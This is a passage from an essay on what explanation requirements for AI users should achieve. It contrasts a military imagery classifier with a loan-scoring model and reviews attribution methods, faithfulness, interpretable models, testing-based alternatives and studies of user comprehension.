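# What explanation requirements for AI users should aim at: comprehension, calibrated trust and bias detection

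## AI explanations and the people who need them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Lawmakers, regulators and buyers have adopted its vocabulary. A statute may give a refused borrower a right to reasons, and a defence contract may call for an "explainable" target-recognition system. An explanation requirement is any such rule that obliges someone to make an AI system, or its outputs, understandable. The wording often leaves unclear to whom and for what purpose. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, attribute the ambiguity in regulations to the lack of a precise definition of an explanation, which they say is missing because different people in different settings need different kinds.

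### Two users

An intelligence analyst is searching aerial and satellite images for military vehicles. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has already drawn a box around each vehicle it detected, with a label and a number, such as "missile launcher, 0.93". The analyst can report the vehicle to a commander, ask for another image, or discard the detection. This classifier is invented, but analysts do work like this. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the Pentagon's research on the subject, describes analysts who must remove false alarms from an algorithm's recommendations and also detect "model drift", the loss of accuracy that occurs as conditions become less like the data a model learned from. Suppose that most of the training images show dry, open country in summer, and that the analyst now works on a wooded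 region in winter.

A bank's loan officer may use software that gives each applicant a credit score and recommends approval or refusal. The officer can follow the recommendation, ask for more documents, or overrule it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the five groups of data used in FICO scores, the familiar American kind, with their weights: payment history counts for 35%, current debts for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and recently opened credit and the variety of credit types for 10% each. The exact calculation behind a commercial score is usually a trade secret.

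Such scores are wrong fairly often. Chen and colleagues trained a range of models on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. Their best model was right 74% of the time. About half of these borrowers defaulted, which made them unusually hard to predict, so the figure does not apply to ordinary lending. But an officer who accepted every output on applicants like these would be wrong about one time in four.

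The loan officer in this example can overrule the score, but not every loan officer can. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) assume that customer-facing staff merely pass on a decision whose logic more senior employees have already settled. An officer in that position needs reasons only to repeat them to the customer.

### Why nobody can read the reasons off the model

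A trained model is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these with a training algorithm rather than by hand. They collect examples with known answers, such as images with the vehicles already labelled or past borrowers who did or did not repay. The algorithm runs the examples through the formula, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times and produces a file of numbers.

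A person can still read the file if the formula is small. In the credit model that Chen and colleagues built, one input is an outside agency's risk rating, where a low rating is bad. An applicant gets 0.782 points towards "high risk" for a rating below 64, another 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for below 76 and 0.768 for below 81, and everyone with a rating gets −1.094. A loan officer could work out on paper that someone rated 33 gets all five, for a total of 1.799, and that someone rated 78 gets only the last two, for a total of −0.326.

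An image classifier may have millions of parameters, and no single one stands for "wheels" or "launch tube". Most parameters affect most outputs, and each one's effect depends on the others. Someone who has the model file can recompute a label exactly and still be unable to explain, in an analyst's terms, which features of the picture led to the label "missile launcher".

Older AI did not have this problem. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing blood infections, worked from rules that people had written and could list the rules behind a given diagnosis. Such systems were expensive to build and failed easily in situations their designers had not foreseen. Machine learning displaced them because it worked better, which is why DARPA called the explainability problem partly a result of AI's success.

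Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that a model may be transparent to its developers but opaque to the doctor or clerk who uses it. A score can also be opaque simply because its owner keeps the formula secret.

### What people offer as explanations

The most common type of explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map. The analyst might see a warm-colored patch over the vehicle, or over the track marks beside it. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a credit score, the explanation is a short list of the main factors, which can be baffling. Chen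 and colleagues describe a borrower whose credit agency praises low credit usage but also warns that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The borrower cannot tell whether to open more accounts.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, with European data-protection law in mind. A case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the standard example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the loan would have been approved at £45,000. This is useful to the applicant, though it doesn't reveal anything about the formula.

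Some explanations compare the current case with similar past ones. Arya and colleagues imagine a loan officer who checks the approval of an applicant, Alice, by looking at earlier approved applicants who resembled her. Chen and colleagues add a rule that sums up such a group. For one applicant, the rule is in effect that all 700 people with an outside rating of 63 or less and card balances at 73% or more of their limit came out as high risk. The 700 are people the model *predicted* would default. The rule doesn't show how many did, so it isn't a track record, though it sounds like one.

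A DARPA slide on the US National Academies website presents a bare confidence score as the state of the art that explanation should improve on. It shows a picture with the output "This is a cat (p = .93)". A tester has to measure whether the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 93 in 100 labels with that score are correct.

Some developers avoid the need for a separate explanation by using an inherently simple model, like the points system above. DARPA assumed in its call that there was an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Chen and colleagues found no such tension in the home-equity data, where their model reached 73.8% accuracy and the best neural network, given the same prepared inputs, reached 73.1%. But each of the 23 columns of credit-bureau data already means something to a banker, while the individual pixels of an aerial photograph have no such meaning,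 so the result gives an imagery analyst little reason to expect the same from a simple model.

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model, covering the model's intended use, training data, test results and known limits. A card for the vehicle classifier might give separate error rates for summer and winter scenes and state that nobody had tested the classifier at night. It describes the model as a whole and contains no information about the detection now on the screen.

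Language models can also write reasons for their own outputs. Given a loan file, a model might recommend refusal "because of two missed payments". The stated reason is itself generated text, and it may not match what drove the recommendation.

Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a step of the computation. For example, they might find units that respond to wheel-like shapes, switch them off, and see whether "truck" disappears from the output. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches the common explanation methods to the people they suit, and lists only developers for circuit tracing.

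### Who has to decide what

Lists of the people who need AI explanations differ. Dhar and colleagues identify four groups, and Tomsett and colleagues identify six. The IEEE's transparency standard P7001, as summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), has five, including accident investigators and expert witnesses. For the two cases here, it is enough to group people by the decision they face.

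| Audience | Vehicle classifier | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| User | Analyst: report this detection, check it or drop it | Loan officer: follow, query or overrule this recommendation |
| Affected person | Whoever is in or near the vehicle; has no say beforehand | Applicant: contest the refusal, or change something and reapply |
| Tester | Does it work in the terrain and weather where the unit will use it, and can analysts work with it? | Is it accurate, lawful and even-handed across groups of applicants? |
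| Developer | What to fix: the data, the model or the display | The same |
| Commander or manager | Whether to act on the analyst's report; whether to field the system at all | Whether to adopt the score, and how much discretion to leave to staff |

Users ask about a single output they have just received, usually with little time, while testers and managers ask about thousands of outputs, most of them still in the future. An explanation that helps one group can therefore be useless to another. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, argues that neither of the two main types of method, transparent models and plausible after-the-fact explanations, automatically meets the recipient's need.

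The audiences for an explanation are sometimes opponents. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a score they understand too well, and that the target of a military operation would like to know how to avoid recognition. A requirement to make a system explainable therefore cannot mean the same thing for the military analyst and the target.

Commanders and managers mostly receive explanations second-hand. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), managers and engineers use them partly to justify a system's outputs to customers and other decision-makers. These explanations can have little substance. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report interviews with 18 professionals, one of whom described handing a commander an answer while admitting, "I do not really know how this answer came out."

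Those interviews also complicate the table, because all but two of the participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Several did not care how the system worked inside. They asked more often about the data behind it and wanted to see it handle more examples. The participants were eighteen mid-career and senior professionals recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so this sample cannot establish what analysts or loan officers in general need. But the interviews do record what people said they wanted, whereas most published pairings of audience with explanation are speculation, as Hoffman and colleagues observe.

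### DARPA and the user's questions

Research on explaining AI dates back to MYCIN, but it became a named and funded field after August 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, announced its Explainable AI programme. The programme aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA defined the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand the rationale for them. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) narrowed this to subject-matter experts who are not AI experts, which fits both the analyst and the loan officer.

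The day after the call came out, the programme manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective bidders. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), list six questions a user might ask a machine. Only the first two are requests for reasons, and they concern a single output: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Three concern performance over many cases: "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The last is how to correct an error. With good test records, a user could largely answer "When do you fail?" without any account of what happens inside the model.

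DARPA planned to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one team to work on the psychology of explanation. The two test problems were close to real jobs. In the first, an analyst decides which items to pursue among those a system has found in a mass of video, images and text. In the second, an operator reviews what a simulated autonomous aircraft did and decides which future missions to give it.

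Gunning's list of measures began with how clear and useful people found the explanations. The harder measures were whether users could predict what the system would do next, tell its strengths from its weaknesses, perform the task better, and trust and use the system appropriately afterwards. Spotting and correcting the system's errors counted as extra credit. The results were mixed. One of the teams reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) that people formed "fantastically wrong" pictures of the systems.

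The field that grew up around the programme expanded beyond the programme's intended user. Afroogh and colleagues, who think XAI should be replaced rather than reformed, complain that the term now covers some projects that seek end users' trust, others that seek debugging tools for developers, and others that seek accountability for regulators.

### Three things a requirement can ask for

Rules about explanation inherit the same confusion, and it helps to sort them by what the supplier has to deliver.

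Some explanation requirements call for a *feature* in the product, such as a heat map, a confidence score or a list of main factors. The buyer can check for it by opening the software. Others call for *disclosure* by the supplier, such as the reasons for a refusal or a description of the training data. A checker reads the document and, if diligent, compares it with the model. Others call for a *result* in the user. For the vehicle classifier, the requirement might be that after a day's training, analysts must reject at least 80% of the false detections in winter scenes without discarding more than 5% of the true ones. Checking this requires testing analysts on images and counting how many detections of each kind they reject.

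DARPA's call included requirements for both a feature and a result. Each development team had to build an explanation interface, and a government evaluator would then measure whether the explanations helped people understand and manage the system. Most drafters have no evaluator, so they stop at requiring a feature or a document. Both are easy to verify and within the supplier's control, whereas a result also depends on the user's training, workload and time. Hoffman and colleagues call the needs people express about explanation "desirements", because an engineer cannot build directly from them.

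If a requirement stops at disclosure, a supplier can fulfil the contract to the letter, with a heat map on every detection, while the analysts go on reporting snow-covered tractors as missile launchers. Disclosure alone is easier to justify when the recipient is the person affected by the decision. A loan applicant may be owed the reasons for a refusal whether or not they lead to a better decision next time. The loan officer, however, needs reasons to decide whether the score is right about the applicant.

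## Explaining how a model works versus enabling a person to use it well

A loan officer who doubts a model's score could get two kinds of help. The supplier could provide a mechanism explanation, an account of the internal process by which a model produced its output. Or a trainer could teach the officer where the scores tend to be wrong, perhaps for people who recently arrived in the country and have almost no credit history.

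An explanation of how a model works is correct if it matches the model, and a checker can confirm that without involving the officer. The training is good if the officer can afterwards follow the score when it is right, overrule it when it is wrong, notice when its errors fall mainly on one group of applicants, and look into a score that seems odd. Checking this requires watching the officer work through applications whose outcomes are already known.

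In general, explaining how a model works doesn't guarantee that a person can use it well, and people can use a model well without such an explanation. Drafters tend to assume that the explanation will produce that ability. It may well do so with the small points model for home-equity credit, because an officer can see that the model has no column for, say, a job that starts next month.

### Four hard cases

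Even if the supplier gives the imagery analyst every weight in the vehicle classifier, the analyst still can't tell which detections to throw out. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that all the weights and training data together would not make even one decision of a deep network understandable, and that nobody can trace the network's failures to particular paths through its layers. The claim about tracing is now dated, because researchers who study circuits do trace some of those paths. But they do it in a laboratory with specialist tools, which an analyst with a queue of images doesn't have.

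Suppose those researchers succeed and produce a completely faithful circuit diagram. It shows that one group of units responds to parallel tracks on the ground and adds strongly to the label "missile launcher". A specialist would see at once that the model could mistake tractors for missile launchers, since tractors leave parallel tracks too, but the analyst couldn't interpret the diagram. Afroogh and colleagues call this a paradox, because deep explanations are faithful but nobody outside the laboratory can follow them, while superficial ones are easy to follow but inaccurate. They are right about any single document meant for everybody, but the specialist can turn the diagram into one sentence of advice, "check the tracks on farmland". A tester can then measure whether that advice helps analysts who have never read the diagram reject more tractors mislabelled as missile launchers.

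A short rule can help even if it is slightly false. Say a classifier marks 1,000 vehicles in a month, 400 of them in snow, and 100 of the detections are false, 90 of those in snow. An analyst who remembers "it can't cope with snow" and rechecks the 400 snow detections could catch 90 of the 100 errors. The rule is wrong about the model, because the classifier does well on open snowfields and the errors come from dark tree trunks against pale ground. Philosophers of science have usually required an explanation to be true. Páez argues that the requirement for understanding is less strict, and borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that help scientists grasp a subject. But if the unit moves to a desert with dark rocks on pale sand, the errors return and a rule about snow doesn't help the analyst catch them.

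A driver who knows nothing about engines can still know that on ice the car takes far longer to stop and slides if the steering is sudden. This is boundary awareness, a user's knowledge of the conditions in which a system works well, badly or unpredictably, and the driver has it without any explanation of the mechanism. The driver also had good conditions for learning it, because a skid follows the mistake within a second, whereas an analyst who reports a launcher in a forest may never hear whether it was one. But when the car makes an unfamiliar noise, knowing how it handles on ice doesn't help, and somebody who understands engines has to look.

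### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what drove the model's output, and plausible to the extent that its reader finds it convincing. A supplier can measure plausibility by asking readers, but has to run experiments on the model to measure faithfulness. Even experts can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. A banker, for example, will find an explanation convincing if it gives the reasons a banker would give, even if something else drove the output.

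Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The usual measure of the imitation's accuracy is agreement, the share of cases in which both models give the same output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an imitation with 90% agreement is wrong about one case in ten, and that a user who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't trust any of the explanations. This objection is stronger if the errors are concentrated in important cases. According to Afroogh and colleagues, imitations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, among the borderline cases that a loan officer most wants explained.

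Even full agreement would not establish faithfulness, since two models can reach the same outputs through different calculations. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a score that never used race could still produce the same pattern. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. This point concerns only what goes into the calculation, and a score that does not use race can still make more errors about one group than about another.

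A heat map can look plausible while giving almost no information about how the model works. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two heat maps, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and the two look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would find it sensible. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones. Some heat-map methods, Guided BackProp in particular, still produced similar pictures, so those pictures did not show what the network had learned.

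An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still look absurd or mislead. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model in which age has no relationship with default. Other inputs do predict default, but they also vary with age, so the model uses age to subtract that variation and get a cleaner signal. An attribution method that ranks age highly therefore describes the model correctly. But a loan officer who reads the ranking as a fact about borrowers will wrongly conclude that older or younger people default more.

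When an explanation looks wrong, people often can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation. In a study that Afroogh and colleagues discuss, a language model chose scanning protocols for neuroradiology requests, and the researchers used heat maps to show which words most influenced its choices. Deleting those words sharply reduced the model's performance, which suggests that the maps were faithful. Yet expert reviewers found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive terms and stressed generic ones. The model may have relied on the wrong words, or the maps may have left out many of the right words it used and the deletion test was too crude to detect the omission.

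A requirement that explanations be "clear" or "meaningful" can therefore be met by an explanation that is merely plausible. Rudin notes that even the European Union's data-protection law leaves unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Part of Rudin's remedy is that a supplier that has only fitted a second model to imitate the first should call the result a "summary of predictions", so that judges and defendants don't mistake it for the first model's reasoning.

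### Explanation, traceability and transparency

The US Defense Department's AI office distinguishes explanations from traceability and transparency. Engineers ordinarily use the three words for different deliverables, and a contract that treats them as interchangeable may secure only the cheapest one.

Suppose an analyst reports a tractor as a missile launcher and an inquiry follows. An explanation is what the analyst had on the screen at the time, such as a heat map over the vehicle. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to its origins through records. It lets the inquiry establish which version of the classifier ran, on which image, who had approved that version, and how many seconds the analyst took to accept the detection. These records would not have helped the analyst, and they don't show why the classifier erred. Transparency is openness about the system in general,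 such as a model card provides. A card stating that the classifier had not been tested in winter might have made the analyst more careful, but only if the analyst had received it before the shift.

Some writers define transparency more strictly. Afroogh and colleagues reserve the term for models whose internal logic an observer can follow from input to output. A buyer who expects this can sign a transparency clause with a supplier who intends to provide only a model card. Traceability becomes more important in systems where several AI agents call on tools and on one another. The order of steps in these systems can vary between runs, and Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant audit trails because an explanation written afterwards is likely to simplify what happened.

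### Can testing replace explanation?

If explanations mislead and tests measure what the buyer cares about, good test results might make explanation unnecessary. British defence authorities lean towards this view, and several philosophers have argued for it: Alex London for medicine, Maya Krishnan for machine learning in general, and Nathan Wood for military systems. Their argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some without the rest.

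London argues that evidence of success can be enough even when nobody knows the reason for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and presents it as a demand for consistency, with diagnostic models held to the same standard of evidence as any other medical intervention. Grote objects that opacity can leave doctors unsure whether good results will carry over to new settings. Aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, but Rudin points out that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment. Tests cover only the conditions that the tester foresaw, and Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, likewise concedes that training can't include every scenario from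 every angle and in every kind of weather.

London adds that theory has often been the worse guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most had a respectable theory behind them. A plausible theory is no substitute for a trial, but trials still need theory, because researchers use it to choose which of countless possible trials to run. For example, a tester with no idea what the vehicle classifier responds to has no particular reason to try it on tractors.

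The next premise is that a buyer can confine a system to the tasks on which it has passed its tests, much as a drug is licensed only for certain illnesses. The best-known test of this idea comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved them. Using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Critics treat the case as proof that doctors must be able to understand how a model works. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die *given the usual care*, and that anyone who used it for a different question without testing it would be at fault.

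London is right about that, but somebody still has to notice that the question has changed. The imagery analyst faces a milder version of the same difficulty. The test report covers wooded terrain in winter, but today's images show half-melted snow in a young plantation, taken with a new sensor. Whether these count as tested conditions depends on which of the differences affect the classifier, and the analyst can't learn that from the report. A second program could flag unfamiliar images, though it too would need testing on images its makers hadn't anticipated. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument, because a person has to make the judgement just when the test results no longer help.

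Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a distinct "black box problem" to solve, and argues that interpretability is an ill-defined means to other ends, such as fairness or privacy, which people should pursue in whatever way works. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked for the reason behind an answer, responds "with an account of how their neurons are firing". A causal explanation doesn't justify an answer, but it can destroy a justification. If a chest x-ray model turns out to respond to a printed word on the image, no doctor who learned this would go on treating its output as a reading of the lungs. Krishnan admits to having made no "decisive case" for giving up concepts such as interpretability.

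Wood holds that the people who deploy a system need to predict its behaviour, and that familiarity with the system helps them more than knowing the reasons for what it does. Wood's example is a soldier who handles a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows why dogs in general behave as they do. Wood argues that explanations mainly help engineers design and repair systems. In combat, a short explanation leaves out subtle factors that matter, and a full one takes too long to read. Commanders may also come to believe, because a system offers explanations, that anybody can operate it, and so treat explainability as a "check box" in place of training.

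Wood's main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. Explaining how Aegis worked would have fixed none of these. A survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), fits Wood's division of labour, since it found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. But the survey records only what organisations do, and users might still have benefited from seeing the explanations. Familiarity with a system also has limits. Wood sets aside systems that keep learning in the field, but an ordinary software update can also change a classifier overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog, and the handler's experience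 is then with the old version.

A requirement in this spirit would make the supplier report missed and false detections separately for each season, terrain and sensor that the unit expects, list the conditions nobody has tested, and repeat the tests after every update. It would not mention explanation. Wood would let only people who had trained on this particular classifier use it. To meet the objections, the drafter should also name the person who decides whether the day's images fall outside the tested conditions, and specify what information that person will have.

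### The case for models that people can read

Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, and concludes that developers should stop building opaque models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is simple enough, or close enough to what experts already know, to serve as its own explanation. Such an explanation necessarily matches how the model works, because it is the model itself.

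The strongest evidence comes from COMPAS. The score draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin sets beside it a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

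share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

The simple model also helps its user in ways largely unrelated to accuracy. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Anyone who reads the simple model's three rules can see what they leave out. Clerical errors are also easier to catch. If each of 130 survey entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), whereas a defendant's lawyer can check every entry when there are only two or three.

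Rudin's other argument is that internal evidence shows *why* a model succeeds, which a test score can't do. Zech and colleagues found that their network for reading chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from a particular kind of machine. A second network that used only the lungs could get the same score on images from the same hospital. The test couldn't distinguish the two, though only the second would be suitable for use elsewhere. Rudin claims that with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, the problem would have been noticed.

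That supports using internal evidence but doesn't show that it is necessary. Zech and colleagues noticed the problem even though they were working with a neural network. A tester could also cover the word on each image and see whether the outputs change, without looking inside the model, but would first have to suspect the word. Looking inside, or even at a rough heat map, can raise that suspicion, and the experiment can then confirm it. Similarly, in Rudin's own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

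The argument is harder to apply to images than to court, credit or grid records. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. The approach also requires domain experts and the ability to solve hard computational problems, which many organisations lack.

Rudin proposes two rules. Under the stricter one, nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Under the milder one, whoever introduces an opaque model must report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates the stricter rule so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. This change in wording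 matters because proving that no such model exists is far harder than answering a rival who has built one. For the vehicle classifier, the milder rule is the practical choice, since it at least obliges the supplier to try interpretable methods. Either rule needs a field-specific definition of "interpretable" because, according to Rudin, no general definition is possible.

### Explanation judged by its reader

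Páez rejects both replacing explanation with testing and requiring explanations to be strictly faithful. An explanation is meant to help somebody understand, so its quality depends on who that person is and what they already know. Doctors and parole officers are not going to become computer scientists, yet researchers often build explanations for people like themselves, a habit that Tim Miller and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, call "the inmates running the asylum". Páez endorses Miller's remedy, which is to start from what psychology and philosophy have established about how people ask questions and judge answers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also questions whether the explanations researchers produce are useful to people affected by automated decisions.

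Páez distinguishes understanding why a model made one decision from understanding the model as a whole, and distinguishes both from functional understanding, which is roughly what the driver on ice has. Wood would accept functional understanding as enough. Páez holds that it falls well short of what explainable AI set out to provide, and recommends approximate models as the best way to go beyond it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also supports approximation, but for more practical purposes. It argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' functional understanding, increase the combined accuracy of clinician and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

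The weakness of this position is that it needs a way to tell a helpful falsehood from a harmful one. "It can't cope with snow" helped until the unit reached the desert. Páez reports a moderate view among philosophers that the central propositions behind someone's understanding must be true, while peripheral ones may be false. A drafter can apply this view by writing a requirement that names the reader, the decision and the time available, for example a loan officer without statistical training who has ten minutes per file. The requirement would then list the few statements that must be accurate, such as which applicants the score handles badly, and let the supplier simplify the rest. Someone would still have to test whether loan officers understood the explanation.

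### Verification in place of explanation

The broadest attack on the field comes from Afroogh and colleagues, who direct it at explanations that a supplier adds to an opaque model afterwards for the benefit of users. They leave interpretable models alone. In their view the field rests on five false assumptions:

- accounts of the algorithm are always necessary for trust, or always good for it
- AI systems reason in much the way people do
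- knowledge comes mainly from computing over data, when people acquire much of theirs by communicating with one another
- an AI system can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by experts
- explanations lead users to trust a system as much as it deserves

The assumptions about trust can be tested by experiment, and some of the results are troubling for the field. In one experiment, people trusted placebo explanations with no useful content about as much as genuine ones. The assumptions about knowledge are much vaguer. A developer can give a loan officer a list of the main factors behind a score without holding any theory of how people come to know things, so refuting such a theory would not undermine the list.

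Afroogh and colleagues also argue on logical grounds against explaining an opaque model (M₁) with a simpler one (M₂). If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ was never opaque and nobody needed M₂. If M₂ matches only in part, the relation between the two is itself obscure, so a third model must explain it, then a fourth, and so on without end. The second half of the argument fails because a partial match doesn't need another model to explain it, just as a street map that leaves out most of a city doesn't need a second map. Users need to know how accurate M₂ is and what it leaves out, and a tester can measure both. The argument does count against a supplier who offers a simpler model without either measurement.

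They propose verification in place of explanation. Qualified experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Users would rely on the certificate as patients rely on acetaminophen, even though scientists still don't fully understand how the drug works. Developers would continue to study how models work internally, but nobody would present the results to users as explanations. A requirement based on this proposal would specify the certifying body, the test protocol, and the events that cause a certificate to lapse.

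This has the same problem as London's argument, since a certificate covers the conditions the experts examined. Afroogh and colleagues would keep users alert with interfaces that make them stop and answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" An analyst who knows about the tree trunks can answer it, but knowing only that the classifier is certified isn't enough.

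## What it means for a user to comprehend an AI system

A user comprehends an AI system to the extent that they can predict what it will do and know when those predictions are unreliable. For the vehicle classifier, this means expecting correct labels on a dry road in summer, expecting false detections among dark tree trunks in snow, and knowing that nobody has tested it at night.

Knowing a system's limits matters more as systems improve. An analyst who could predict every label a classifier assigns would not need the classifier. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move, but can safely predict that it will be a good one, as long as the game follows the standard rules.

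Comprehension is different from feeling informed. In *Better Together?* (2024), a study of novices who discussed an AI system with the help of explanations, most participants rated their understanding as unchanged afterwards, yet described in their own words how it had improved. *Better Together?* interprets this to mean that people rate their understanding relative to the information in front of them. A detailed explanation also shows people how much there is to know, so their ratings may stay the same while they learn. If so, comparing ratings from people who saw an explanation with ratings from people who didn't reveals little, because the two groups are using different scales.

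Satisfaction is a judgement about the explanation. A loan officer may find a list of four factors clear and complete but still be unable to predict how the model will score the next applicant.

A person can also understand machine learning without comprehending a particular system. An engineer who has never used the vehicle classifier can explain how training works but wouldn't know that it mistakes tractors for missile launchers. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly distinguishes reciting knowledge from applying it. Someone who memorises a textbook may pass the exam but then fail on a related new problem.

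### The classifier that always answers

A mental model is a user's picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. The US Defense Department's AI office gives the example of an operator who believes that a classifier can answer "I don't know", when in fact it always returns its best guess.

Suppose the classifier has four categories: tank, truck, bus and missile launcher. For each image it computes a score for every category, scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and outputs the category with the highest score. An image of a combine harvester might get 0.31 for truck, 0.29 for missile launcher, 0.22 for tank and 0.18 for bus, so the classifier outputs "truck". The operator wrongly assumes that the system would give no answer if it didn't recognise the object, and reports a truck.

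The rest of the operator's mental model may be accurate. A heat map over the harvester's wheels would only strengthen the mistake, but one sentence of training would correct it. The supplier could instead make the belief true by having the software return "unknown" whenever the top score is below, say, 0.6. That would catch this harvester but not an unfamiliar object that happens to score 0.9, so the operator would still need to know that some unfamiliar objects won't be labelled "unknown".

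The operator lacks awareness of the system's limits, and there is little evidence that explanations provide it. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether plain-language explanations let people diagnose the limits of a system that answers questions about pictures. The researchers manipulated the system's input in some cases and compared people's judgements with and without explanations. Participants had difficulty building an accurate mental model of the system, even in this simple case.

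### Asking users to predict outputs

The most direct test of comprehension is to ask the user to predict the system's output. In forward simulation, the user predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and its output, then predicts what the output would be after a specific change to the input. Researchers call a model "simulatable" if people can make these predictions.

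Testing whether users can predict a model's outputs can overstate how well they understand it. If a credit model is right 83% of the time, a loan officer who always knew the true outcome would correctly predict 83% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that someone who always answered with the true outcome would score only 50%. They also kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because some explanations reveal the model's output.

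They tested 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten of the students came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. Each test used one of five kinds:

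- LIME, which gives each feature a weight
- Anchor, which gives a rule that is enough to fix the output in most cases
- a prototype, meaning the most similar case the model has learned
- a series of small edits that ends when the output flips
- a combination of all four

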